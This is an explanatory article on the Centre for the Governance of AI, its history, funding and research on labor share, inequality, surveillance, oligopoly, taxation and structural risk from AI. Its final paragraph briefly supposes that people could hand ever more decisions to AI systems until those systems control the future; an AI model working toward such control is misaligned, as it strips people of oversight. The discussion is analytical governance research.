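# The Centre for the Governance of AI on societal adaptation and the political economy of advanced AI

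## What GovAI is and the terms its research uses

The Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI, is a nonprofit think tank with offices in London and Washington. Its researchers study what increasingly capable artificial intelligence means for security and the economy, and what governments and companies could do about it. GovAI says more than a hundred people a year take part in its full-time fellowships. Much of its research concerns how AI developers should test and manage their own models. For nearly as long as GovAI has existed, its researchers have also studied how advanced AI affects the rest of society, including workers, national economies, the contest between attackers and defenders, and the distribution of power.

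### From Yale to Oxford to London

Accounts date GovAI to either 2016 or 2018, depending on whether they count its predecessors. *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a 2021 GovAI post, traces it to a research group on the global politics of AI at Yale in 2016, followed by a program at Oxford in 2017 and the Centre itself in 2018. The Centre was part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied humanity's long-run prospects. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, directed the Centre from the start.

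The founding premise was that AI would probably transform the world within decades, which was a guess in 2016. Ben Garfinkel, a founding member of the Yale group and now GovAI's executive director, recalls in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive systems at the time, which played Go and Atari games, were "more or less toys".

GovAI left Oxford because DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, offered Dafoe a senior role. The university told the organizers that he could not hold both posts, and that GovAI's standing as an Oxford center depended on his appointment there. They chose to set up a nonprofit, which they had already been considering because it promised less administration and more freedom to expand. Garfinkel became acting director in 2021, and Dafoe became president. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, acted as fiscal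 sponsor, lending the new organization its legal status while GovAI completed its own registration. GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year as an independent organization.

A reader of the 2021 announcement was quick to point out that after Dafoe's move, an employee of an Alphabet company would be helping to run a body that studies how states might regulate companies like Alphabet. The organizers agreed that the problem needed managing. Under the policy GovAI published during the sponsorship years, staff and affiliates had to withdraw from decisions in which they had a moderate or strong conflict of interest, and the organization accepted no donations from for-profit companies. According to GovAI's *Team* page, Dafoe is now an affiliate and holds no office, but he is one of four affiliates listed there who work at Google DeepMind. Another affiliate directs the AI program at Longview Philanthropy,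 which funds GovAI. These ties are not evidence that anyone skewed a conclusion, but they are relevant because GovAI's researchers have written on who should receive the profits of AI companies.

In 2019 GovAI had a core team of seven researchers. By the end of 2025 it had 40 full-time staff in permanent and visiting posts, up from about 30 a year before, and 17 of them made up the research team proper. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in London. It hosted 81 three-month fellows that year (74 according to Garfinkel's opening note to the annual report) and received about 18,000 applications for those places. Since the end of 2025, John Halstead has become director of research, and Markus Anderljung, who previously directed policy and research, has become principal researcher.

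GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double what it spent in 2024. About 60 percent went on staff and fellows, and about 20 percent on premises and equipment, including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. The rest went on contractors, events and travel. The money comes from philanthropy. GovAI names Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as its institutional donors for 2025, and individuals also give through online platforms.

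GovAI has grown substantially since 2022. By July of that year, according to the EA Forum's encyclopedia-style entry *Centre for the Governance of AI*, Open Philanthropy had given it nearly $3 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund over $600,000 and Effective Altruism Funds over $170,000. In 2025 alone, GovAI spent about three times the sum of those gifts.

### Political economy, labor share, diffusion

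Political economy is the study of how political power and economic life shape each other. For example, a town council might limit the number of taxi licenses. The limit keeps fares high, which makes license holders richer, and they spend some of that money persuading the council to keep the limit. Someone who studied only the fares or only the council would miss how each affects the other. The same could happen with AI, since whoever owns the most capable systems earns the income from them and can use it to buy influence over the rules.

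The labor share is the fraction of a country's income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software. It equals *wL/Y*, where *w* is the average wage, *L* the number of workers and *Y* total income. Suppose a café has $1,000 a day left after paying its suppliers. The staff take home $600 and the owner keeps $400, so the labor share is 60 percent. The owner then installs machines that raise the daily sum to $2,000, and increases the staff's pay to $800. The labor share has fallen to 40 percent even though the staff earn a third more, so a falling labor share does not necessarily mean falling wages.

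Economists care about this ratio partly because it has moved so little. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, starts from two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957. In industrial economies, output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and labor's share of income stays roughly constant. The usual explanation is that production needs both people and machines, but only machines accumulate as the economy grows, so people are the bottleneck. The most profitable inventions are therefore those that raise what each worker can produce. Effective labor then keeps pace with the stock of machines, and the split of income between the two stays steady.

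The growth literature defines "transformative AI" against this background. In the first version of the review, Trammell and Korinek (2020) called AI transformative if it might break one or both of the regularities. The later version is more specific and calls AI transformative once it makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. "Advanced AI", the phrase GovAI uses in its mission statement, is looser. It means systems substantially more capable than those in wide use when the author was writing, so what counted as advanced in 2018 may be ordinary office software by 2026.

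Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more developers and users over time. Satellite navigation, for example, began as a military system, spread to ships and expensive cars, and is now in nearly every phone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines its central term, societal adaptation, as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability. Adaptation therefore means changing things other than how far the technology has spread.

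GovAI's labor research relies on a second, slower sense of the word: how long firms take to reorganize their work around a tool, which can be long after it is available to everyone. Sam Manning, a senior research fellow at GovAI, said in Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) that technologies of this kind have historically taken "on the order of multiple decades" to deliver their full gains in productivity. Institutions change slowly, he said, and people need time to learn when a new tool is reliable. The two senses can therefore imply very different amounts of time for preparation. Someone worried about a dangerous capability has to watch how quickly it becomes available, which may be a matter of months, while someone worried about jobs also has to watch how quickly employers put it to use.

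### What counts as GovAI's work

GovAI publishes some reports under its own name. Its staff also write papers for journals and working-paper series, and its affiliates, most of whom work elsewhere, write papers that other institutions publish. GovAI's ties to its collaborators are deliberately loose. In the 2021 announcement, one of the organizers expected that other employers would pay most of these collaborators and that GovAI would not supervise them closely.

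A paper's inclusion in a GovAI annual report is therefore weak evidence that GovAI wrote it. For 2020, GovAI listed a report on trustworthy AI development led by OpenAI researchers. Of its 59 contributing authors, three were GovAI researchers and six were affiliates. An affiliate's paper can show what people around GovAI were thinking about, but it does not establish what the organization would endorse.

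Eight pieces or groups of work make up the strand on societies, economies and power:

- **2018:** Allan Dafoe's research agenda for the governance of AI.
- **2019:** an article by Remco Zwetsloot and Dafoe on accidents, misuse and structural risk, the last being risk that arises from the incentives and environment in which people act.
- **2019:** a model by Garfinkel and Dafoe of how the balance between attack and defense changes as both sides invest more.
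- **2020:** *The Windfall Clause*, by O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, on a promise by AI firms to give away part of any extremely large future profits.
- **2020, revised up to 2025:** the review of growth models by Trammell and Korinek.
- **2024:** the framework for societal adaptation by Bernardi and colleagues.
- **2026:** *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, by Manning and Aguirre.
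- **2020 onward:** work by staff and affiliates on the concentration of power in markets and states.

The agenda and the windfall clause report are plainly GovAI reports. Dafoe was director of the Centre when it issued his agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute. The Centre issued the windfall clause report in January 2020, and a version appeared in the proceedings of an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. By the end of that year, three of the report's six authors had main jobs elsewhere: Cullen O'Keefe at OpenAI, Peter Cihon at GitHub and Carrick Flynn at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank. The report still counts as GovAI's because GovAI states that it ran the project.

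People at the Centre wrote both of the 2019 works, which were published elsewhere. Garfinkel and Zwetsloot, who had joined that year as doctoral scholars, each wrote one with Dafoe. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, which models attack and defense, is an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, and GovAI listed it among its academic publications. The article on accidents, misuse and structure ran in *Lawfare*, an outlet for commentary on law and national security, and GovAI listed it as an op-ed. It is best read as a short argument for a way of looking at risk rather than as a research paper.

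GovAI is also closely tied to the adaptation framework, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. Anderljung, on GovAI's staff since its Oxford years, is one of the paper's five authors, and GovAI carries it on its website. Manning and Tomás Aguirre, who wrote *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, are both on GovAI's current staff list, Aguirre as a research scholar, a visiting post of about a year. They released the study in January 2026 through the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the American body that circulates economists' working papers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also published it later that month.

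The growth review is hard to classify. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek first published it as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, a separate research institute at Oxford where Trammell worked. Korinek was a professor at the University of Virginia and a GovAI affiliate, so GovAI's report for 2020 listed the paper under "selected publications by research affiliates". The report for 2021 moved it to the main list, under the economics of AI, among papers to which team members had contributed. By then GovAI had relaunched as a nonprofit and named Korinek to its core team as Economics of AI Lead, but the paper itself had not become a GovAI project.

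The paper's later record does not mention GovAI. The review became an NBER working paper in October 2023. The title page of the September 2025 revision lists Trammell at Stanford and Korinek at Virginia and the NBER, and the acknowledgments mention the Brookings Institution and Virginia's business school but not GovAI. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the final version in 2026, according to its NBER listing. The review therefore began as affiliate work by two academics, one of whom led GovAI's economics research for part of the time they were revising it. It belongs in an account of GovAI because it set out the economics of full automation for the people around the Centre, but it would be a mistake to quote it as GovAI's position on wages or growth.

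Korinek's status also matters for the work on concentrated power, which has no single author or publisher. In 2020, GovAI issued a technical report in which O'Keefe examined how national security has affected American antitrust decisions, and Aaron Tucker of Cornell published a conference paper with Anderljung and Dafoe that touches on market concentration. JVI's 2024 biography, *Anton Korinek*, still lists the GovAI title alongside his posts at Virginia and Brookings, but his name is absent from the current staff page. A paper he wrote in 2024 is therefore by a GovAI team member who also held posts at two other institutions, while a 2026 paper would need some further link to GovAI to be credited to it.

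## The 2018 research agenda and its questions about politics, distribution and transition

GovAI's work on societies, economies and power began with *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), which listed questions for researchers over some fifty pages and offered few answers. Dafoe defined the field as the study of how humanity can best manage the transition to advanced AI. He warned in the preface that the document could feel like a "firehose" and that it strayed beyond his expertise. He declined to rank the questions, and he kept to extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already gave those priority.

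Dafoe sorted the questions into three clusters and compared them to the work of building a city. The *technical landscape* covers what AI systems could do, how soon, and how hard it is to make them safe. Its counterpart in the city is the price and strength of steel. *AI politics* covers firms, governments, researchers and the public. Like a city's developers, residents and businesses, they want different things and may damage one another in getting them. *Ideal governance* covers the laws, norms and institutions that people would build if they could cooperate well enough, which Dafoe compared to the city's master plan.

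The clusters depend on each other. For example, the political question of whether two states can agree to limit AI depends partly on the technical question of whether an outsider can inspect a system and tell that it is safe.

### Why governance is a separate problem from safety

Dafoe distinguished AI safety from AI governance. Safety deals with how engineers build a system, and governance deals with the circumstances in which people build and use it, including whether they have the incentives, time and resources to do so well. One reason to separate safety from governance is that developers may not use a safety technique even if it exists. Dafoe described a range of views on how much developers would have to spend on safety to reliably prevent catastrophe: 1 to 10 percent of a system's development cost on the easy view, 10 to 100 percent on the medium view, and more than 100 percent on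 the hard view.

Whether a developer will take precautions depends on what it loses by being careful. Suppose winning a race is worth *V*, coming second is worth *v*, and caution lowers the chance of winning by *d*. Caution then reduces the developer's expected payoff by *d*(*V* − *v*), on top of the direct expense. If second place is nearly as good as first, this loss is small. If the winner takes almost everything, even an inexpensive precaution becomes hard to justify, and engineering can't change that.

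Some harms can also occur when every AI system works as its makers intended. Dafoe called these "AI systemic risks", meaning bad outcomes that emerge from many agents competing and cooperating. His example was a nuclear war that nobody set out to start, without any accident or misuse of AI. AI might change how secure each side's weapons are before states have time to develop new understandings, and this could lead to war. Zwetsloot and Dafoe developed this idea the next year. Even in peacetime, the benefits of a perfectly safe system might go to very few people, because someone would own it.

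### Labor displacement and inequality

Dafoe thought AI was very likely to increase inequality. Once a service is digital, another copy costs almost nothing, so the best provider can serve everyone and the second best earns little. AI would also displace middle-class jobs, and the trend he saw in 2018 was for replacement jobs to pay less. As machines do more of the work, labor's share of income falls. Capital ownership is much more unequal than wages, so total income becomes more unequal.

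Suppose the richest tenth of a country earn 30 percent of all wages and own 80 percent of all capital. With a labor share of 60 percent, they receive 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 50 percent of national income. If the labor share drops to 40 percent and nothing else changes, they receive 60 percent.

The assumption that nothing else changes matters a lot. If people owned capital in proportion to their wages, the drop would leave the distribution as it was. A government could also tax the gain and return it to everyone else. The harm therefore occurs only if AI replaces labor more than it assists it, a condition explored in the later growth models, and if ownership stays narrow while governments do little about it.

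Dafoe cared about inequality partly because of its effect on government. He cited a study of 17 European countries in which people with more automatable jobs supported redistribution more. In another study he cited, of 15 European democracies, people more exposed to automation leaned toward nationalist and radical-right parties. This is decent evidence that losing work changes people's politics, but it concerns older kinds of automation, so it is a weak guide to the size of AI's effect.

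### Surveillance and control

Dafoe expected search queries, emails, face recognition and location data to make it easy to learn about people's behavior, intentions and friendships. A state could use this information to find its opponents, and power would shift toward whoever could use the data. Autonomous weapons with no human in the chain of command would remove another check on rulers, because no soldier could refuse an order. In the podcast interview *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world for the possibility* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he pointed out that many authoritarian governments fell because soldiers would not fire on citizens.

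This could end in lasting dictatorship only if a state wanted the tools and could combine them, and citizens had no way to counter its power. The interviewer suggested that a major state needed only the will, and Dafoe added that the public would also have to fail to defend itself.

The agenda includes some possible defenses. Cryptography might let police search data for evidence of crime without reading the rest. AI could help voters coordinate, for example by letting someone commit to a third party only if 40 percent of the electorate did the same. A personal AI adviser could make it easier to follow politics, but Dafoe suspected that a good one would need something close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across many domains. If he was right, tools of repression could be available well before such an adviser.

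### Natural global oligopolies

Dafoe argued that AI services tend toward a global oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers, because developing them is expensive and serving another customer is cheap. Customers also supply data, which improves the product and attracts more customers. Countries without a leading firm may then abandon free trade to protect a national champion, as countries have done with cars and aircraft. Dafoe called this "AI nationalism" or "AI mercantilism".

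The prediction holds only if the loop keeps improving the product substantially. If the millionth customer's data improves the product much less than the thousandth's did, a newcomer can get close to the leader with far less data. The prediction also requires that competitors cannot copy the leader's methods, which is why Dafoe asked whether firms patent their AI innovations or keep them as trade secrets.

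The agenda's examples were Google, Facebook and Amazon, but I would not put much weight on them. People stay on Facebook largely because their friends are there, and Amazon's advantage comes partly from its warehouses. These companies show that digital markets can become concentrated, but that doesn't establish that AI is the cause.

### Taxation

Redistribution could offset much of this inequality, but only if governments can collect the money. Dafoe worried that profitable AI firms would leave countries that taxed them to pay for retraining or welfare, and that governments would undercut one another to keep them.

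If two countries each tax half of a $100 billion pool of mobile profits at 25 percent, each collects $12.5 billion. If one cuts its rate to 20 percent and attracts the whole pool, it collects $20 billion. If the other then matches the cut, the pool splits evenly again and each collects $10 billion. Both are worse off than at the start, and each still has a reason to cut further.

A race to the bottom on tax can happen only if profits are easy to move and governments fail to agree on a common rate. Dafoe raised the possibility that profits are not easy to move, because AI assets and markets may be rooted in particular territories. A firm can book its profits abroad more easily than it can move its customers, so a tax on sales might survive where a tax on profits would not. Dafoe also asked whether governments could negotiate and enforce a global tax system. He placed the race to the bottom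 in "slow scenarios", in which other forms of transformative AI are still decades away.

### Shifts in national power

AI could make some states much richer or better armed than others. Dafoe saw a danger that a state expecting to be far weaker in ten years might prefer to fight now. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which relies on each side being able to retaliate after an attack. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, he described how satellite images and undersea sensors might reveal most of the submarines and mobile missiles that states rely on for retaliation. A first strike would be tempting only if the attacker could find nearly all of these weapons, because the other side could retaliate with the rest.

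A race to build AI requires large gains from being ahead, or at least a belief in them. Dafoe illustrated this with Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Media and security analysts seized on the remark, but Putin had been speaking off the cuff to students about their science projects. He also said Russia would share its AI because a race would be dangerous. If one government treats such a remark as policy, its rivals have to worry about how it will react.

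Dafoe listed six conditions that favor an international agreement, and AI looked unpromising on four of them, including easy verification and weak incentives to cheat. He was more hopeful about trust because he thought relations between China and the West were more cooperative than those between rivals in past arms races. That view was generous even at the time, since the same agenda discusses the Trump trade war.

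### Agreeing before anyone knows who will gain

Ideal governance starts from what people would build if they could cooperate. Dafoe asked what the public, cultural groups, researchers, elites, governments and companies each want from AI, and how to mediate when they disagree. He doubted that anyone knows their own values well enough to fix them permanently, so he wanted principles that could "learn with us". He saw security and autonomy as two basic principles in tension.

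The tension is sharpest over institutions. Preventing a catastrophe might require central control of AI development, or close surveillance of AI projects and the power to shut them down. But a tyrant would want to capture an institution with that much power. Dafoe listed familiar protections, such as elections, independent courts, divided powers and constitutional rights, and urged the field to recruit political scientists instead of reinventing their subject. He did not explain how those protections would restrain a body strong enough to police the great powers.

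He was more specific about timing, suggesting that people may find it easier to promise to share wealth before they know who will have it. Suppose ten people each have an equal chance of winning $1,000, and each values money by its square root, a simple way to represent extra money mattering less the more one has. The gamble is worth 0.1 × √1000, or about 3.2, to each of them. Splitting the prize equally would guarantee each person $100, which is worth √100 = 10. All ten should therefore agree to share before the draw, but the winner should want to back out afterward.

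This reasoning applies better to people than to states or firms. A state that wants to outrank its rivals gains little from an equal share, and a company that believes it is ahead has less reason to sign an agreement. Agreement therefore becomes less likely as it becomes clearer who is ahead. The windfall clause was GovAI's attempt to secure agreement before that happened.

### Deriving policy from the features of the transition

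Dafoe had been working on these questions with Carrick Flynn and the philosopher Nick Bostrom since 2016. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed, without defending it, that AI far beyond human ability will arrive this century, and asked what policymakers should then want. They used what they called a "vector field" approach to try to avoid choosing between moral and political views.

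A vector field assigns a direction to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and the direction is how someone who holds it should move as the world changes. In the paper's notation, a person who now gives economic equality the weight *X* should give it the weight *f*<sub>Y</sub>(*X*) under special circumstances *Y*. The method is useful if people with very different positions, such as a libertarian and a socialist, should move the same way, even if they may still end far apart.

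Bostrom and colleagues calculated that paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year out of 5 percent of world output would require an economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017, or about six doublings. At the historical pace of one doubling of output per person every 35 years, that would take about two centuries, but they thought advanced AI could greatly shorten it. Someone who cares only slightly about poverty might oppose such a payment today but accept it in that richer economy, where it would cost relatively little. Bostrom and colleagues concluded that it becomes more important to ensure that powerful actors are at least slightly generous than to make them very generous. They called this aim "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity.

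"Public Policy and Superintelligent AI" argues that superintelligence would expose everyone to risk, including a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI, so fairness requires that she share in the benefits. It also separates two ways in which the transition could redistribute wealth and power: "concentration", in which fewer people hold more, and "permutation", in which different people end up on top. The paper calls the aim of limiting both "continuity".

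The claim to neutrality looks weakest on continuity. If everyone swapped places at random, the poor would gain on average, as the authors conceded in a footnote. They replied that people who favor redistribution usually want less inequality, and would not be satisfied if a few poor people traded places with the rich. That is fair, but it gives someone at the bottom little reason to value continuity for its own sake.

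The aims can also conflict. The agenda allows that averting catastrophe might require a "singleton", a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which would be an extreme concentration of power. It does not explain how to weigh this against continuity, and it leaves concrete proposals to later research.

The paper goes further toward answers than the agenda does, but it depends more on its starting assumption. It also considers digital minds, which might suffer unnoticed or outnumber other voters by copying themselves, whereas the interested parties Dafoe listed in the agenda are all human. The agenda's questions about jobs and taxes remain worth asking even if superintelligence never arrives. Dafoe listed them among the challenges from near-term AI in *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, the slides for a talk.

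### Which questions could researchers answer?

In an appendix to the agenda, Dafoe set out criteria for a good forecasting question. One criterion is that the question should be specified so well that nobody later has to ask what it meant. He wrote this for forecasts of AI progress, but it is a reasonable test for the political questions too.

Several of the agenda's questions are specific enough to research, or could be with a little work. A researcher can measure labor's share, survey the public about AI, or estimate how readily firms move their profits when tax rates change. The question of whether a race is more dangerous when the leader is only narrowly ahead is precise enough to model, and Dafoe cited one model in which competition is fiercest when the racers are far apart. By contrast, "What are humanity's common values?" has no obvious method or stopping point, and neither does his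 request for a simple and appealing vision of what cooperation could bring. The surveillance questions fall in between, since a researcher would first have to choose a country, a technology and a measure of control.

In May 2018, Dafoe told listeners of Wiblin and Harris's podcast that the field was too uncertain about which core problems were "precise enough and modular enough" to focus on, and advised newcomers to choose according to their skills and interests. This is sensible advice for an individual, but a field that grows this way will have gaps in subjects that nobody with the right training takes up, and tax seems to be one of them.

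Dafoe (2020) later proposed a different standard for judging research. His essay *AI Governance*, which has the same main title as the agenda, estimated that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than written answers, such as trained experts and their access to decision-makers, but gave no calculation for the figure. The idea has some merit, because plans made years ahead rarely fit the crisis that arrives. But almost any agenda that attracts talented people would pass this test, whether or not its questions were good. The agenda also didn't settle how the field should organize itself. Five years after the agenda, the literature review *Advanced AI governance* (2023) still found a lack of clarity about the field's different research programs.

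The agenda's most important omission, given GovAI's later work, is adaptation. When Dafoe discussed the spread of dangerous capabilities, he mostly asked whether leading developers should prevent it, and he gave no section to how a society might cope afterward. He also considered the domestic questions less relevant if AGI came within ten years, which leaves little guidance for a government facing rapid progress and mass job loss together. The three clusters had no separate place for turning long-term goals into current policy, though Dafoe added "policy" as a fourth heading in his slides.

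The table matches the main political and institutional questions to later work. It draws on the eight works in GovAI's strand on society and power, the projects in Dafoe's slides, and the topics GovAI listed for 2020. It also draws on GovAI's *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, which is about preparing for a "constitutional moment" when people can create lasting institutions. "Nobody" means that none of these sources addressed the question directly, although a smaller paper may have touched on it.

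| Question in the 2018 agenda | Later GovAI work | Who took it up? |
|---|---|---|
| What will AI do to jobs, labor's share and inequality? | Trammell and Korinek's growth review; Manning and Aguirre's study of US workers | Staff and affiliates |
| Will surveillance and autonomous weapons entrench authoritarian rule? | Work on concentrated power in states | Staff and affiliates, in part |
| Will AI markets become global oligopolies? | O'Keefe's report on antitrust and national security; 2020 work on corporate intellectual property | Staff and affiliates |
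| Will countries compete away their taxes on AI firms? | None; the windfall clause concerns voluntary giving | **Nobody** |
| Will AI shift military power and make war more likely? | Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of attack and defense; Zwetsloot and Dafoe's article | Staff |
| Which AI assets will states treat as strategic? | 2020 work on the logic of strategic assets | Staff and affiliates |
| How could states avoid or end an AI race? | Dafoe and Waqar Zaidi's historical research on controlling powerful technology | Staff and affiliates, in part |
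| How will public opinion on AI develop? | Baobao Zhang and Dafoe's surveys | Staff and affiliates |
| Whose values should count? | None; Bostrom and colleagues began their paper before the agenda | **Nobody** |
| Which institutions could carry a society through? | GovAI's review of institutions that emerged in 2020 | Staff, in part |
| What can people agree on before they know who will gain? | O'Keefe and colleagues' windfall clause | Staff and affiliates |
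| What shared vision could motivate cooperation? | None | **Nobody** |

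## The 2019 article on accidents, misuse and structure

The 2018 agenda acknowledged that AI could do serious harm even if every system worked as its makers intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) developed this point in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. Most analysts at the time divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant that someone used AI unethically, usually out of malice, for example to fake a video of a politician. An accident meant that a system behaved in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe agreed that both happen but thought this division hid many causes of harm and many remedies.

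### The last link in the chain

A harm usually comes at the end of a long series of causes. People who think in terms of accidents and misuse tend to look only at the last cause, either the system that malfunctioned or the person who abused it. Their remedies target that cause through ethical guidelines for engineers, restrictions on obviously dangerous technology, and punishment for culprits. Looking at earlier causes may reveal more places to intervene.

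The earlier causes often lie in what social scientists call structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances in which people act. A technology can change these even when it works properly and no one misuses it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe gave the example of European railways before the First World War, whose schedules interlocked so tightly that a government had to mobilize its army quickly and completely or not at all. On a prominent interpretation of the war's origins, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive and uncertain governments into a very large war.

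Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledged that historians and political scientists still debate how much the railways mattered. If some governments wanted a war anyway, the railway schedules may better explain how fast it spread than why it began. The example shows how a technology that works properly could make war more likely, but it is weak evidence that this has ever happened.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe used a counterfactual test to separate structure from individual behavior. If the risk would be about the same had one agent behaved differently, the cause lies in the situation. The misuse view focuses on changing a malicious person's motives or access to the technology, and the accident view on changing an engineer's competence or caution. Both imply that changing one agent should make the harm much less likely, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that in many situations it would not. They compared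 this to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set off the snow.

In an invented example, ten hikers cross a slope, each with an independent 20 percent chance of starting an avalanche. The chance of at least one avalanche is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 89 percent. If one hiker stays at home, it is still about 87 percent. But if the slope is made safer, so that each hiker's chance drops to 2 percent, the total falls to about 18 percent. With only two hikers, each with a 20 percent chance, keeping one at home cuts the risk from 36 to 20 percent. The result of the test is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how many other people could cause the same harm.

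### AI changes structure, and structure changes AI

The effect runs in both directions. AI can put pressure on people to make risky choices, even if they are competent and mean well. The threat to nuclear deterrence, which Dafoe had raised in the agenda, shows how indirect this can be. If AI made a state fear that it could no longer retaliate, that state might escalate first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself. The war that followed might not involve any AI systems, but AI would still have made it more likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe added that it remained to be seen how plausible this scenario was.

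Cyber conflict has a similar problem. A state that wants to protect itself has a reason to break into a rival's networks in advance, and the rival cannot easily tell this apart from preparation for an attack. Many analysts worried that AI would help attackers more than defenders, a question Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled the same year. If AI did favor attackers, each side would feel more pressure to break in first.

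Zwetsloot and Dafoe also saw structural causes behind several economic worries about AI. AI may give employers a reason to replace workers with machines, and an employer who refuses may lose customers to cheaper competitors. AI may also make personal data easier to collect and sell. Monopoly, another of their examples, fits the counterfactual test less well, because a single dominant firm could decide to treat its customers better. The structural claim must be that the advantages of size would soon produce another such firm if this one stepped aside.

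Existing structures can also make AI systems more dangerous. In early 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed someone, and commentators first blamed its vision system. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared an overly sensitive brake would make the car look bad compared with competitors' cars. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. More and better engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressures.

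Armed forces face this problem too. Bob Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, knew that autonomous weapons could cause accidents. He still expected the United States to build them if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed".

A national legislature can reduce such pressure by putting every firm under the same safety and liability rules, so that careful firms do not lose out. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the biggest obstacle to this was that regulators lack resources and competence. Nobody has the authority to impose such rules on states, so they would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw the line, and then find ways to monitor one another and punish cheating.

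Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to start on this work while relations were fairly calm. They cited the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as evidence that states can succeed. They conceded that such agreements may be temporary, and the United States had left the missile treaty in 2002.

### Dafoe's 2020 essay

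Dafoe extended the idea in his 2020 essay on the value of AI governance research, where he linked it to three pictures of advanced AI. In the superintelligence picture, one or a few systems far surpass human abilities. In the ecology picture, many kinds of AI systems interact, some like agents and others more like services or companies. In the general-purpose technology picture, AI resembles electricity or steam power, and even mundane systems transform society, for example by changing the cost of surveillance or the demand for labor.

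Accidents and misuse are easiest to see in the superintelligence picture, where a wiser or more careful person could prevent the disaster in the moment before someone switches the system on. In the other two pictures there may be no such moment. Dafoe compared them to the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, results that are hard to blame on any one person or group.

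The choice between these pictures affects where money and people should go. If superintelligence is likely to emerge suddenly from one laboratory, it makes sense to concentrate on the few laboratories that might build it. If the risk is spread across many scenarios, existing institutions matter more, and the field needs people who understand them. Dafoe gave weight to all three pictures, so he argued for a broad portfolio of research.

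He also argued that people worried about human extinction should care about structure. Even if AI never causes a catastrophe directly, it could make one more likely by weakening democracies or upsetting the balance between states. Dafoe called these effects existential risk factors and compared them to smoking, since a policy that reduces smoking may do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) continued this work by examining indirect routes from existing kinds of AI to existential catastrophe, without assuming that anyone builds artificial general intelligence.

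The essay's most ambitious claim was that competition can lead people to give up anything they value that gets in the way of winning, including privacy and equality, just as it led people in the Uber case to give up some safety for performance. Dafoe called this value erosion. He argued that in the long run, the companies, countries or AI systems that survive might be those that gave up the most.

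A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since people pay extra for safe cars and baby products, and that the problem arises only when an unsafe product harms third parties. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help a developer win. He suggested treating competitive pressure as the slope of the curve relating effort to the chance of winning. If *p*(*x*) is the chance of winning with effort *x*, and the prize is worth *V*, the expected gain per unit of additional effort is *p*′(*x*)*V*. A competitor who cares only about the payoff will sacrifice anything worth less than that.

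Dafoe expected the slope to be flat for a competitor who is far ahead or far behind, and possibly steep when two are level. The 2018 agenda had cited a model with the opposite result, in which racers compete hardest when they are far apart, so the answer depends on how one models the race. He also held that competition can erode safety even without harm to third parties, though such harm makes the problem worse, because people will risk their own safety to keep up. That seems right, but the reader's point still limits the claim, since competition need not erode safety where customers can recognize it and will pay for it.

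### A type of risk, or a way of analyzing any risk?

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called structure a perspective, but other writers soon listed it as a third type of risk. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, listed structural risks alongside accident and misuse risks. Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, warned that this causes confusion. Any risk can have structural causes, so they thought it made no sense to ask how much of the risk from AI is structural. A better question is how far a particular risk would fall if people faced different incentives.

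Clarke and Whittlestone thought the structural perspective brings out two groups of cases. In the first, incentives make risks from AI worse, as in the Uber crash. In the second, AI only changes the background, so the dangers hardly look like AI risks, as in the nuclear example. Both groups overlap with accidents and misuse. If researchers release a language model to improve their reputations and propagandists use it to spread lies, the harm has a structural cause and is also misuse. Other cases involve neither malice nor incompetence. For example, capable people might hand more and more decisions to AI systems to avoid falling behind, until the systems control the future.

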